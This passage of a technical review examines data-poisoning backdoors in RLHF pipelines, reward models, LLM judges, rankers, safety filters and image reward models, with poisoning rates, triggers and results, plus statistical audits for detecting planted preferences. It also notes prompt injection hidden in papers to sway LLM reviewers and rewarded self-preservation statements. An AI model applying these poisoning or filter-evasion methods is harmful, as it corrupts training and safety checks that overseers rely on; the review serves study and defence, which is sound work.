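Every attack with a starting rate above 5.3% succeeded, but that rate was not a minimum, since six attacks succeeded from 5.3% or below, one of them from 0.8%. The accuracy threshold is closer to a requirement, but three attacks, all on SHP, met it and still failed. Both thresholds come from looking at the results afterwards, and a different set of targets would probably have changed them.

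### PPO takes more poison than the reward model does

In best-of-N training, one harmful answer among 32 candidates is enough to give the policy a training example, provided the poisoned reward model ranks it first. The backdoor is harder to learn with PPO, because the policy has to write a harmful answer to a triggered prompt and receive a high score for it before an update can make such answers more likely.

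Rando and Tramèr trained LLaMA-2 policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters against their poisoned 7B reward models. They then took 224 test prompts, generated an answer to each with and without the trigger SUDO, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. (They removed the trigger before scoring, so that only the answer could affect the result.)

Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs (212) was enough to corrupt the reward model, but the policy did not produce clearly more harmful answers to triggered prompts until 5% (about 2,100) were poisoned. The effect grew at 10%. The larger policy was no more resistant than the smaller one.

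Two changes lowered the required poisoning share to 3%, or about 1,300 pairs. One was running PPO for two epochs (passes over the prompts) instead of one. The backdoor was still weaker than with 5% poisoning and one epoch, even though the policy was trained on more triggered prompts (about 2,600 versus 2,100). Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoning share matters more than the number of triggered prompts seen in training. Another explanation is that the reward model was less corrupted, since poisoning 3% of the pairs had reversed fewer of its rankings than poisoning 5%.

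The other change was to poison only the most harmful conversations about murder. This worked well on prompts about murder but carried over only weakly to other subjects. The reward model had generalized much better. Poisoning murder pairs alone had reversed its preferences on the general test set, so some of what a reward model learns evidently does not transfer to the policy.

Ordinary prompts continued to get answers that the clean reward model scored as harmless, but those scores are weak evidence that the backdoor was well hidden. In samples that Rando and Tramèr published, the policies trained at 10% poisoning respond with only an ellipsis to several harmful requests that lack the trigger. Such a response is harmless but would puzzle anyone testing the model.

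### Poisoning two stages at once

Sanderson and colleagues found PPO even harder to attack through the reward model alone. They used Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, with a phrase in the prompt as the trigger, and counted how often the final policy complied with harmful requests containing it. They could poison the supervised fine-tuning examples, the reward model's preference pairs, or both:

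| Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model | Compliance with triggered requests after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Clean | Near zero |
| Clean | 5% of pairs poisoned (about 2,100) | Near zero |
| Poisoned | 5% of pairs poisoned (about 2,100) | High, except on Qwen3 1.7B |

The first row is striking because the policy had complied with more than 90% of triggered requests before PPO. Clean PPO removed the behaviour. (The chart for the second row bears the name of Qwen3 1.7B, the one model that resisted the combined attack, so the label may be a mistake. Scores from a clean reward model show the same pattern for Llama-3 8B.)

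Both results follow from the PPO objective. Maximizing reward minus β times the drift penalty gives, at the optimum, a policy proportional to

π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the policy before PPO. The reward multiplies probabilities that already exist. Suppose that all harmful answers to a triggered prompt have one score, all harmless answers have another, and the two differ by 2 points. With β at 0.3, the value Sanderson and colleagues used, PPO would ideally multiply or divide the odds of a harmful answer by e^(2/0.3), or about 790.

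| Chance of a harmful answer before PPO | After PPO, clean reward model | After PPO, poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Under 0.001% | 7% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 89% |
| 90% | 1% | Over 99.9% |

The 2-point gap is invented, but the pattern matches the experiments. A clean reward model almost eliminates a strong backdoor, and a poisoned one has little effect on a policy that rarely writes harmful answers. In practice the top right figure would be even lower, because PPO cannot reward an answer that the policy never writes. A policy that writes a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries has only a 19% chance of writing at least one across 2,100 triggered prompts.

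### Does the starting policy explain the disagreement?

At a poisoning share of 5%, the reward model attack worked for Rando and Tramèr and failed for Sanderson and colleagues. Both used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and swapped labels at random, but their policies had very different training before PPO:

| | Rando and Tramèr | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | Llama-3 8B; Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B |
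| Supervised fine-tuning data | Preferred answers from HH-RLHF, including the poisoned pairs | 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests, nearly all with refusals |
| Measure of success | Score from a clean reward model | Compliance, judged by inspection |

Rando and Tramèr's attack therefore poisoned the fine-tuning data as well as the reward model. They explain in a footnote that they left the poisoned pairs in the fine-tuning data for simplicity and that the attack also works with clean data, but they report no figures for that case. Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, had trained their policies to refuse. The simplest reading is that Rando and Tramèr's policies wrote harmful answers often enough for PPO to reinforce them, while Sanderson and colleagues' policies did so only when the fine-tuning data were also poisoned.

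Some other results fit this reading. Dutta and colleagues' anger trigger worked with PPO when only 1% of the training pairs (roughly 425) were poisoned, but their policies were easily made to give harmful answers. Even those trained with the SUDO trigger instead of the anger trigger did so for many of the angry requests.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) provides a cleaner test, using reward models that had learned to favour answers containing the word "AI". The paper used PPO with these reward models to train two policies that had no earlier special training to use the word. The share of answers containing it rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. A corrupted reward model can thus shift a clean policy when the behaviour is already common, though in this case not very far.

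Two observations suggest that the starting policy is not the whole explanation. First, Rando and Tramèr found that supervised fine-tuning on their poisoned data alone did not produce a backdoor that worked on new prompts, even at a 10% poisoning rate. Their policies must therefore have had some looser tendency to write harmful answers, which the paper does not measure. Second, Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack even with 10% of the reward model's pairs (about 4,250) poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the attack requires a minimum model capacity. That may be right, but the result would look the same if the small reward model had failed to learn the reversal. An experiment could test the starting policy's role more directly by holding one poisoned reward model fixed and varying only how often the policy misbehaved at the start.

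Sanderson and colleagues got their strong results when one attacker used the same trigger in both stages. When they gave each stage its own trigger in Llama-3 8B, with 1% of the refusal examples and 3% of the reward model's pairs poisoned, the first trigger had no measurable effect after PPO and the second had almost none. They describe their finding as a danger from several attackers who each seem harmless alone, but attackers who don't coordinate and poison different datasets would have to choose the same trigger by luck.

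They also say that clean training only deactivates a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. As evidence, they point out that the backdoor is strong when the later stage is poisoned, but those runs included no clean stage that could have removed it. In a more informative three-stage experiment, they planted the backdoor in supervised fine-tuning, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor mostly failed to come back, which suggests that the clean stage had done more than deactivate it.

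### When clean training leaves a backdoor alone

Clean reinforcement learning does not always remove a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) started with an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) whose supervised fine-tuning had been poisoned, and trained it further on 200 clean customer-service tasks. The training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Rewards were based on whether the agent completed the task, without a learned reward model. Success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to about 45%, but the attack success rate on tasks with the trigger stayed at 99.6% or above.

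The result of the agent experiment probably differs from Sanderson and colleagues' because their clean reward model gave low scores to harmful answers, which were what the trigger elicited. In the agent experiment, an attempt could misbehave and still complete the task, so the reward did not penalize the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a similar result for backdoors planted in pretraining, where clean DPO left the attack success rate essentially unchanged and GRPO sometimes lowered it a little.

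Clean training can make a planted behaviour more common if the behaviour helps the model earn reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a weak tendency to consult an outside server, controlled by the attacker, that supplied good answers. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 consulted the server in at most 0.2% of cases. After reinforcement learning with clean data and a clean reward, they consulted it in 40–98% of cases on prompts like those in training and in 13–30% on unfamiliar ones.

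The timing resembles that of the best-of-N loop. In one Qwen3-8B run, the rate of the planted behaviour stayed at zero for the first 144 training steps and was close to 100% by step 300. A second model, with a weaker planted tendency, showed no such rise in 600 steps. So a poisoned ranking can amplify a rare behaviour, but so can any other reward that the behaviour increases, provided that the policy shows the behaviour at least occasionally.

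### Direct preference optimization

DPO trains the policy directly on the attacker's answers, so the policy doesn't have to discover them, and one would expect less poison to be enough. The best comparison is again from Sanderson and colleagues, who used the same preference data and trigger for DPO and PPO. With clean supervised fine-tuning, poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs (about 640) made Qwen3 1.7B comply with 92.8% of triggered requests, and poisoning 2% (about 850) made it comply with all of them. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect on the policy trained with PPO.

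Poisoning the supervised fine-tuning data helped here too, but it wasn't essential. Splitting a budget of 1.5% into 0.5% for fine-tuning and 1% for DPO raised compliance to 100%. The split attack also used fewer poisoned examples, about 450 instead of 640, because the fine-tuning percentage is calculated from refusal examples only.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, made the best-known claim that DPO is more fragile than PPO. They reported that 0.5% of the pairs, or 212, was enough for DPO, against the 4–5% that Rando and Tramèr had needed. But the two figures are not alike. The 0.5% applies to pairs that the attacker selected with the help of a model already trained on the clean data, while Rando and Tramèr's main result used random pairs. GPT-4 rated the answers of the poisoned Llama 2 7B models for harmfulness on a scale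 from 1 to 5, here after five epochs:

| Poisoning share (pairs) | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 43) | 2.3 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% (212) | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% (about 425) | 2.2 | 3.46 |
| 4% (about 1,700) | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% (about 2,100) | 2.93 | 4.32 |

DPO also needed about 4% when the pairs were chosen at random, so most of the reported advantage came from selecting the pairs. Selecting them requires detailed knowledge of the model under attack, because the most useful pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a smaller β made DPO easier to poison. This fits the formula for the optimum, in which a small β lets the policy move further from its starting point.

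*PoisonBench* (2024) also tested rDPO, a variant designed to tolerate noisy labels, and found it more vulnerable than other variants. The method is meant to handle accidental labeling errors, but poisoned labels are all wrong in the same direction.

Learning the attacker's preference is still not the same as acting on it. In October 2026, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reported an attempt to make two models criticise AI, unasked, whenever a prompt concerned AI. The attacker's answer in each poisoned pair took a negative view of AI, and the rejected one gave similar information without it. One epoch of DPO, with 10% of the pairs poisoned, had these effects:

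| Model | Attacker's answer more probable, poisoned training pairs | Criticises AI on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% before, 98.7% after | 1% before, 30% after |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% before, 99.6% after | 1% before, 7% after |

The paper's tentative explanation is that DPO trains on the relative probability of two answers. Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5, making it about 150 times less probable, and that of the rejected answer by 25. The gap between the two has widened by 20, so the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13 even though the model is now less likely to write the preferred answer.

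This may also explain why the same method worked so much better for Sanderson and colleagues. When the rejected answer is a refusal, making it less probable leaves compliance as the obvious alternative, but when it is an ordinary paragraph about AI, countless other ordinary paragraphs remain. This is only a conjecture, because the experiments also differ in models, triggers and training settings.

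### Amplification without an outside attacker

The training loop can amplify a property that no outsider planted in the preference data. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering. It can happen whenever a policy's better answers tend to share an irrelevant feature. People prefer those answers for their quality, but the labels don't record the reason, so the reward model learns to reward the feature as well.

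In one demonstration, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, on prompts containing the words "can you", it wrote either good answers that mentioned AI or poor ones that did not. They sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt formed a preference pair. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. None of the labels were falsified. Rankings by human judges showed a similar pattern (36.1% and 1.3%).

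A reward model trained on these pairs scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of new pairs whose answers were otherwise similar. Best-of-N with this reward model raised the share of selected answers that mentioned AI from 20% with one candidate to 60% with 16. PPO and DPO both raised it to 100%. Best-of-N also amplified nine less trivial biases, including promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, sexism, and statements expressing self-preservation.

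Switching to a trustworthy reward model did not solve this problem, although it does when the original reward model is poisoned. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that preferred the version without "AI" when the answers were otherwise similar. Best-of-N still selected more answers with the word as the number of candidates grew, because those answers were better. This increase disappeared when the researchers made the two kinds of answer about equally good, but when the answers with "AI" were only slightly better, their share of the selected answers still rose from 11.0% to 33.2%.

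In these experiments, the researchers trained the policy to produce answers whose quality was linked to an unwanted feature. Hahm and colleagues say it is still an open question whether ordinary training produces such a link. An outsider could also create one by poisoning the policy's earlier training, which would corrupt the ranking without changing any preference labels.

Collecting new preferences from the trained policy eventually slowed the amplification, because by then nearly all of its answers mentioned AI. In most new pairs, both answers contained the word, so the reward model could learn nothing about it from them. In the fifth round of collecting data and retraining from the original policy, both the bias and the quality of the answers increased much more slowly.

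## Backdoors in language-model judges, document rankers and image reward models

Many developers also rank answers with a language-model judge, a chatbot that reads an answer and writes a verdict. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, sort judges by how many answers they read at once. A judge may grade one answer, pick the better of two, or put a longer list in order. These verdicts can determine a model's place on a leaderboard, which examples go into training data, whether a chatbot may answer a prompt, and which documents a search returns.

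A judge that grades from 1 to 5 produces many more ties than a reward model, whose score can take almost any value. A backdoor can't lift an answer above one that earned a 5 without the backdoor. This limit gives a leaderboard little protection, because the ranking depends on an average over many questions and few models earn a 5 every time without it.

Grading judges are also trained differently from reward models. A reward model learns by comparing two answers, so anything they share cancels out. A grading judge learns to reproduce the grade of a single answer, so each poisoned example can directly teach it to give a 5 to answers containing a certain word.

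### Three levels of access

In *BadJudge* (2025), Tong, Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who enters a model in a contest and has also corrupted the judge's training data. The attacker trains the entry to put the trigger in all its answers, and the judge learns to give such answers the top grade. (The judge reads the question, the answer and the grading criteria as one prompt, so a word in the answer can serve as a trigger.)

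The judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, fine-tuned on 100,000 graded answers, of which the researchers poisoned 10% (10,000). The entry was based on Llama 3 8B and answered 80 questions from the benchmark MT-Bench. The attacker had one of three levels of access:

- **Web poisoning:** The attacker publishes text with the trigger and hopes that developers collect it. Other people assign the grades, so the attacker's best option is to put the trigger in excellent answers.
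- **Malicious annotator:** The attacker controls the text and the grades but not which examples the developer uses. Answers of any quality get a 5.
- **Poisoned weights:** The attacker trains the judge and offers it for download. The attacker can then poison only answers that did not deserve a 5.

The researchers tried three triggers: a rare string ("cf"), a writing style and a sentence structure.

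| Access | Trigger | Average grade before | Average grade after | Top grades before | Top grades after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | Rare string | 1.31 | 2.33 | 0% | 1.25% |
| Web poisoning | Style | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0% | 0% |
| Web poisoning | Structure | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0% | 0% |
| Annotator | Rare string | 1.35 | 2.96 | 0% | 25.0% |
| Annotator | Style | 2.38 | 4.62 | 13.8% | 85.0% |
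| Annotator | Structure | 1.38 | 1.70 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Poisoned weights | Rare string | 1.51 | 4.90 | 0% | 93.8% |
| Poisoned weights | Style | 1.77 | 4.00 | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| Poisoned weights | Structure | 1.77 | 4.71 | 5.0% | 87.5% |

The entry did not deserve these grades. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used for comparison, gave it an average of 1.6 to 1.7.

According to the paper's abstract, web poisoning inflates grades by 20%. This matches the one-point rise on a five-point scale for the rare string; the other two triggers slightly lowered the grade. Web poisoning is weak because the answers containing the trigger were already excellent. Their quality explains the grade of 5, so the judge has little need to learn anything about the trigger. When a poor answer gets a 5, by contrast, only the trigger can explain the grade.

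More access did not always help, however. With the style trigger, the annotator got more top grades than the attacker who controlled the weights.

A trigger can also be placed in the question or the grading criteria. With poisoned weights, the entry received a grade of 5 on 60.0% of questions when the rare string was in the question and on 67.5% when it was in the criteria. This probably matters less for a ranking, since all the entrants answer the same questions under the same criteria and the trigger would raise all their grades.

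Tong and colleagues also tried to sabotage a competitor whose model had been made to output the trigger. When the attacker had at least annotator access, the poisoned judge gave the lowest grade to 95–100% of the competitor's answers, up from an already high 64–81% before the attack.

### What 1% of the data can do

*BadJudge* is best known for reporting that an attacker who controlled the weights tripled their score by poisoning 1% of the judge's data (about 1,000 examples) with a one-token trigger. The paper's text gives a rise from 1.4 to 4.6, with top grades on 81.2% of questions, but its detailed table gives a rise from 2.03 to 4.54, slightly more than double, with top grades on 76.3%.

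The attack was clearly effective, but it may have been easy to notice. According to the same table, the judge's exact agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers fell from 45.0% to 22.5%, when picking one of five grades at random would give 20%. (The text mentions a drop of only about five points.)

Judges that choose between two answers had a similar problem. The researchers compared the attacker's entry with Google's Gemma-9b-it. An attacker who controlled the weights, used the rare string and poisoned 10% of the data raised the entry's win rate from 22.5% to 95.0%. But the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary pairs fell from 78.75% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from random choice. Anyone who tested this judge before use would probably discard it. Rando and Tramèr's reward models, by contrast, lost no accuracy on ordinary pairs.

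The annotator's attack failed on these pairwise judges (27.5% before, 25.0% after), and the style and structure triggers failed at every level of access. The broad claim that judges are vulnerable is therefore based mostly on results for graded answers. For pairwise comparisons, the supporting evidence comes from one conspicuous trigger string, used by an attacker who controls everything.

Tong and colleagues suggest that leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena are at risk, since 1% of the Arena's data would be only 2,400 questions and 900 votes. Because people cast those votes, the attack would affect a judge trained on the data but not the Arena's own ranking.

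### When the attacker supplies a candidate

In best-of-N, a backdoor can promote a marked answer only if the language model happens to write one. An attacker who enters a contest can submit the marked candidate directly, and it then only has to score high enough. The same is true of anyone who can publish a web page, submit a paper or list a product for sale.

The clearest measurement of how a backdoor changes rankings comes from search. Tong and colleagues inserted the trigger string "cf" into 20,000 (10%) of the 200,000 passages they used to train a document ranker built on BERT, a small language model. They then tested where a document with the trigger ranked in the results of 6,980 queries.

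| Position of the attacker's document | Clean ranker | Poisoned ranker |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.687% | 96.9% |
| In the top five | 3.13% | 98.0% |
| In the top ten | 6.81% | 98.5% |

With the clean ranker, the document reached the top ten about ten times as often as it came first, as expected if it landed at a random position among roughly 150 documents. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for best-of-N, it would have to win more than 99.9% of pairwise comparisons to come first among 150 in 96.9% of cases. None of the language reward models in the earlier sections had such a strong preference in its main tests. Ordinary ranking quality fell only a little, with the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the right document) going from 0.226 to 0.205.

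A backdoor in the ranker spares an attacker the work of writing documents that a clean ranker will place highly. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) tested existing attacks that plant documents for a chatbot to find, and most of them stopped working once a ranker trained on clean data reordered the search results. The paper also constructs documents that rank better, but this takes careful writing and, for its full method, access to the ranker's internals.

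In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) attacked an earlier stage of search, the retriever that selects passages from a large collection. The trigger was a grammatical error in both the query and the attacker's passage, so ordinary users could set off the backdoor by accident. The planted passages made up 0.048% of a collection of 21 million, or about 10,000, and the retriever almost never returned them for correctly written queries.

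Language models that recommend products are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025), the attacker places the trigger in the titles of items the model may recommend.

Backdoors were harder to plant in models that review academic papers. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used 2,247 pairs of conference papers and reviews to train Qwen2.5-14B as a reviewer that would write "strong accept" when a paper contained the trigger. The model did so in at most 56% of cases, even when half the training data were poisoned. The researchers suspect that a short trigger phrase has less influence in a very long paper.

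An author may not need a backdoor to get a favorable review from a language model. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple instructions hidden in a paper could raise acceptance to as much as 100% with ordinary, unpoisoned models. Many of those models already recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time, so the instructions often could not raise it much.

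### Safety filters

A safety filter labels each prompt safe or unsafe rather than ranking candidates, so the attacker only has to change one verdict. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data of a Llama Guard filter with 1 billion parameters (the paper gives no count). The clean filter already labelled 45.03% of toxic prompts safe. Poisoning raised that share to 82.87%, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 92.7%. The abstract gives the final share as 89%, but the results table and the main text put it at about 83%.

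Llama Guard 4, a newer and larger filter with 12 billion parameters, did no better. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) made it miss up to 96% of harmful prompts by poisoning 1% of its training examples (about 60).

### Merging two judges

As a defence, Tong and colleagues propose model merging, which averages the weights of two judges fine-tuned from the same base model. One judge grades single answers and the other compares pairs. Developers already merge such judges to get both abilities in one model, so the defence adds little work. In the test, both judges had the rare-string backdoor.

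| Access | Top grades, before merging | Top grades, after | Pairwise wins, before merging | Pairwise wins, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | 1.25% | 1.25% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| Annotator | 25.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Poisoned weights | 93.8% | 0% | 95.0% | 58.8% |

Merging worked very well as a defence for grades. Against poisoned weights, it lowered the average grade from 4.90 to 1.62 and raised agreement with GPT-4o-mini from 45.0% to 53.8%. For pairs, the merged judge still preferred the attacker's answer 58.8% of the time, compared with 22.5% before any poisoning, and merging made the web attack stronger. The abstract's claim that merging cuts attack success to near zero therefore does not hold for pairs.

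According to the paper, the defence works because averaging dilutes the planted change in each set of weights. The idea comes from *BadMerging*, a study of backdoor attacks on merged models. Such attacks suggest that an attacker who expects the defence could prepare for it.

The alternatives did worse on grades. Further fine-tuning on clean data reduced the share of top grades to 6.25% but left the average grade at 2.79, and it requires data the developer knows is clean. Showing the judge five worked examples left the share of top grades at 75.0%. A detector that looks for out-of-place words flagged 93.75% of answers with the rare string, but also 82.5% of answers without it.

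Merging also cannot help when the fault is outside the weights. Judges usually follow a written rubric, which an attacker can edit. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for natural-looking rubric edits that preserved a judge's accuracy on a benchmark but lowered it on a different set of prompts. Accuracy on the second set fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Policies trained on the judge's labels learned the shifted preferences.

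### Image reward models

Developers of image generators use reward models that score how well a picture matches its prompt. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoned two of these, CLIP-RM and ImageReward, with an attack called BadReward. They used about 900 poisoned pairs, 2% of a dataset of roughly 45,000.

Duan and colleagues consider an attacker who submits pairs of images but can't choose the labels. One image looks normal to people, but small changes make the reward model's image encoder register it as something else. The other image is plainly worse, so honest annotators should prefer the altered one. In a small study of 120 pairs, they did so 91.67% of the time. Rechecking the labels would not remove these pairs, because the labels are correct. When statistical detectors were set to flag 1% of clean pairs, the best caught fewer than 7% of the poisoned ones.

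They then used a version of GRPO to train two image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, against poisoned reward models. The table compares results on prompts with the trigger, before and after the attack. The third column gives the percentage of pairs in which CLIP-RM gave the higher score to the image with the target, and the last two give the percentage of generated images that contained the target.

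| Trigger | Target | CLIP-RM prefers target | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "traffic accident" | Blood | 26% → 98% | 3% → 61% | 5% → 93% |
| "attractive lady" | Black skin | 44% → 97% | 2% → 52% | 2% → 68% |
| "CEO" | Baldness | 49% → 95% | 5% → 63% | 9% → 65% |
| "fruit" | Strawberry | 56% → 100% | 9% → 86% | 6% → 90% |
| "cat" | Anime style | 45% → 91% | 4% → 53% | 0% → 2% |
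| "old" | Eyeglasses | 51% → 90% | 27% → 84% | 8% → 88% |

ImageReward gave similar results, scoring the target higher in 88–98% of pairs after poisoning. It scored the bloody image higher in only 8% of pairs before the attack and in 90% afterwards.

The attack failed in one case, anime cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The reward models had learned to favour the style, but the attacker could not supply candidate images, and the clean generator did not produce the style once in 256 images. Duan and colleagues tentatively suggest that training therefore had almost nothing to reward. SDXL produced the style in 4% of images before training and 53% after, though the two generators differ in other ways as well. DPO, which trains directly on the attacker's images, did somewhat better with Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only 16% of its cats were in anime style.

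## How inspecting rankings can reveal a backdoor

A backdoor in a reward model matters because it moves some answers up the ranking. Anyone who can get the model's scores can look for that movement, even without the training data or the network's weights. *Best-of-Venom* shows the movement in ranking maps, and a statistical test can estimate how often a similar map would appear by chance.

### Comparing ranks with chance

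The test needs a suspicion to start from, such as that the reward model favours praise of Coca-Cola. An auditor then does the following:

1. Sample N candidates for each of many prompts.
2. Mark the candidates with the suspected property, without looking at the scores.
3. Score and sort the candidates.
4. Set aside prompts where no candidate or every candidate is marked, because their order cannot show a preference.
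5. Compare the ranks of the marked candidates with the ranks they would have if the property made no difference.

Suppose prompt i has N_i candidates, of which m_i are marked. If the property does not affect the score, every candidate is equally likely to rank first, so the probability that a marked one ranks first is m_i / N_i. The sum of these fractions over all prompts is the expected number of prompts with a marked answer on top. Dividing that sum by the number of prompts gives the expected top-ranked rate.

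Take 50 prompts with 2 marked candidates out of 32 in each. Chance puts a marked answer first on 50 × 2/32, or about 3, of the prompts. The binomial distribution gives the probability of larger numbers:

| Prompts with a marked answer first | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 61% |
| 7 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.09% |
| 14 | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 40 | less than 1 in 10^38 |

Seven would already pass the usual 5% threshold, and 40 rules out luck for any practical purpose.

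First places ignore most of the ranking, so it helps to compute a second number. Within each prompt, compare every marked candidate with every unmarked one and count the comparisons that the marked candidate wins, with half a win for a tie. Chance gives 50%. The example has 2 × 30 comparisons per prompt and 3,000 in total, which sounds like a lot of data, but they are not independent, because each marked candidate carries the same score into 30 of them. The Mann–Whitney test, a standard test on ranks, allows for this. It gives the number of wins in one prompt a variance of

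m(N − m)(N + 1) / 12.

Over the 50 prompts, the share of wins then has a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, so a share above about 55% is significant at the 5% level. Treating the comparisons as 3,000 independent coin flips would give a standard deviation of 0.9 points and cause many false alarms.

The top-ranked rate and the share of wins can differ widely. If the two marked answers always rank second and third, they win 97% of their comparisons but never come first. If one always ranks first and the other last, the top-ranked rate is 100% and the share of wins is exactly 50%. This could happen if only some wordings of the property activate the backdoor.

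Ten prompts are usually enough to detect a strong backdoor. Suppose a marked answer wins 90% of its pairwise comparisons. Under the earlier bell-curve model, a lone marked answer among 32 would then rank first on 42% of prompts. Two first places in ten prompts are enough to pass the 5% threshold, and this backdoor would produce at least two about 96% of the time. At a win rate of 80%, that probability drops to 68%.

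Finding usable prompts may take more work than the test itself. If 0.5% of the language model's answers have the property, only 15% of prompts will have at least one such answer among 32 candidates, so finding 50 usable prompts requires about 340 prompts and 11,000 candidates. The auditor could write answers with the property instead, but they might differ from what the language model would produce.

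Marking errors also make the result less clear. PaLM 2, which classified tone in *Best-of-Venom*, was right on 90.2% of the 480 generated answers that Baumgärtner and colleagues checked by hand. In the 50-prompt example, a classifier that wrongly marks 5% of the ordinary candidates adds 1.5 false marks per prompt to the 2 real ones. If the correctly marked candidates win 95% of their comparisons, the measured share falls to about 76%. That preference is still easy to detect, but a weaker one could go undetected.

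### Preferences that nobody planted

If marked answers came first in 40 out of 50 rankings, this would show that the reward model gives higher scores to marked answers, or to something that goes along with them, but not that anyone planted this pattern.

A clean reward model can also fail the test against chance. The clean model that Baumgärtner and colleagues trained on SHP scored answers mentioning their targets above the originally preferred ones in 64.7% of pairs. Under the bell-curve model, a single marked answer with that win rate would rank first among 32 on about 8% of prompts, compared with 3% by chance. Over 200 prompts, it would rank first about 17 times instead of 6, a result that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

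On HH-RLHF, the error is in the opposite direction. The clean model preferred answers with the mentions in only 22.2% of pairs, which corresponds to ranking them first on about 0.2% of prompts. A reward model that ranked such answers at chance would not look suspicious, even though it would be ranking them far higher than a clean model does. The right baseline is therefore how a clean reward model would rank the same candidates, and 50% is only a substitute for it.

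Ordinary training can also turn a weak pattern in honest data into a strong preference, so a reward model that strongly favours some feature may not have a backdoor. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data. It compared features such as length and list formatting in preferred and rejected answers, and concluded that preference models often rely on such features more than the human choices justify.

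### Swapping names and matching answers

If the marked answers praise Coca-Cola, the simplest control is to replace the name with Pepsi in each of them, change nothing else, and score the answers again. If they fall in the ranking, the name affected their scores.

Baumgärtner and colleagues ran this swap on pairs of answers. The preference for the poisoned answer fell in all 24 of their poisoned reward models, by between 0.2 and 52.9 percentage points, and in four of them by less than 5. The smallest drop came from the SHP model meant to favour criticism of Coca-Cola, which preferred the poisoned answer in 87.1% of pairs with the original name and 86.9% with Pepsi. An auditor who relied on the swap would have cleared that model. A large drop is good evidence of a preference for a particular name, but a small one doesn't rule out a planted preference, because it can spread to similar names.

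The auditor needs to control for quality and for length, since an answer that mentions a brand name tends to be longer. One way is to sort each prompt's candidates into groups of similar length and quality, shuffle the marks at random within each group, and recompute the top-ranked rate. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often random marks produce a rate at least as high as the real ones. The quality ratings have to come from people or another model, because the suspect reward model would rate the marked answers highly if it had a backdoor.

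Comparing answers that praise a company with answers that criticise it controls for the name and, at least in *Best-of-Venom*, for most of the difference in length. 50% is still the wrong baseline, since the clean HH-RLHF model preferred the favourable mention in 64.4% of pairs, presumably because people like pleasant answers.

### Re-ranking with a clean reward model

The most direct control is to rank the same candidates with a reward model that the auditor trusts. Both models then score answers with the same length, quality and patterns typical of the language model, so any difference between the rankings must come from the reward models.

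Suppose that on the 50 prompts the suspect model puts a marked answer first 40 times and the clean model 6 times. What matters is the prompts where they disagree. Say that on 35 prompts only the suspect model chose a marked answer, and on 1 prompt only the clean model did. If the two had the same preference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 35 to 1 or more in that direction would have a probability of about 1 in 2 billion. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.)

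Baumgärtner and colleagues made such a comparison in the re-ranking described earlier, though they did it to estimate what would happen if an attacker could poison only the supervised fine-tuning data. The clean model rarely picked an answer that mentioned the target unless most of the candidates mentioned it.

The gap closes late in training because most candidates are marked by then. If 30 of 32 are marked, even a reward model with no preference puts a marked one first 94% of the time. An auditor should therefore take candidates from an early version of the policy. After the third round of the attack that promoted praise of Antifa on HH-RLHF, every top-ranked answer praised the group, so re-ranking would have revealed little, although anyone who read the answers would have noticed the praise.

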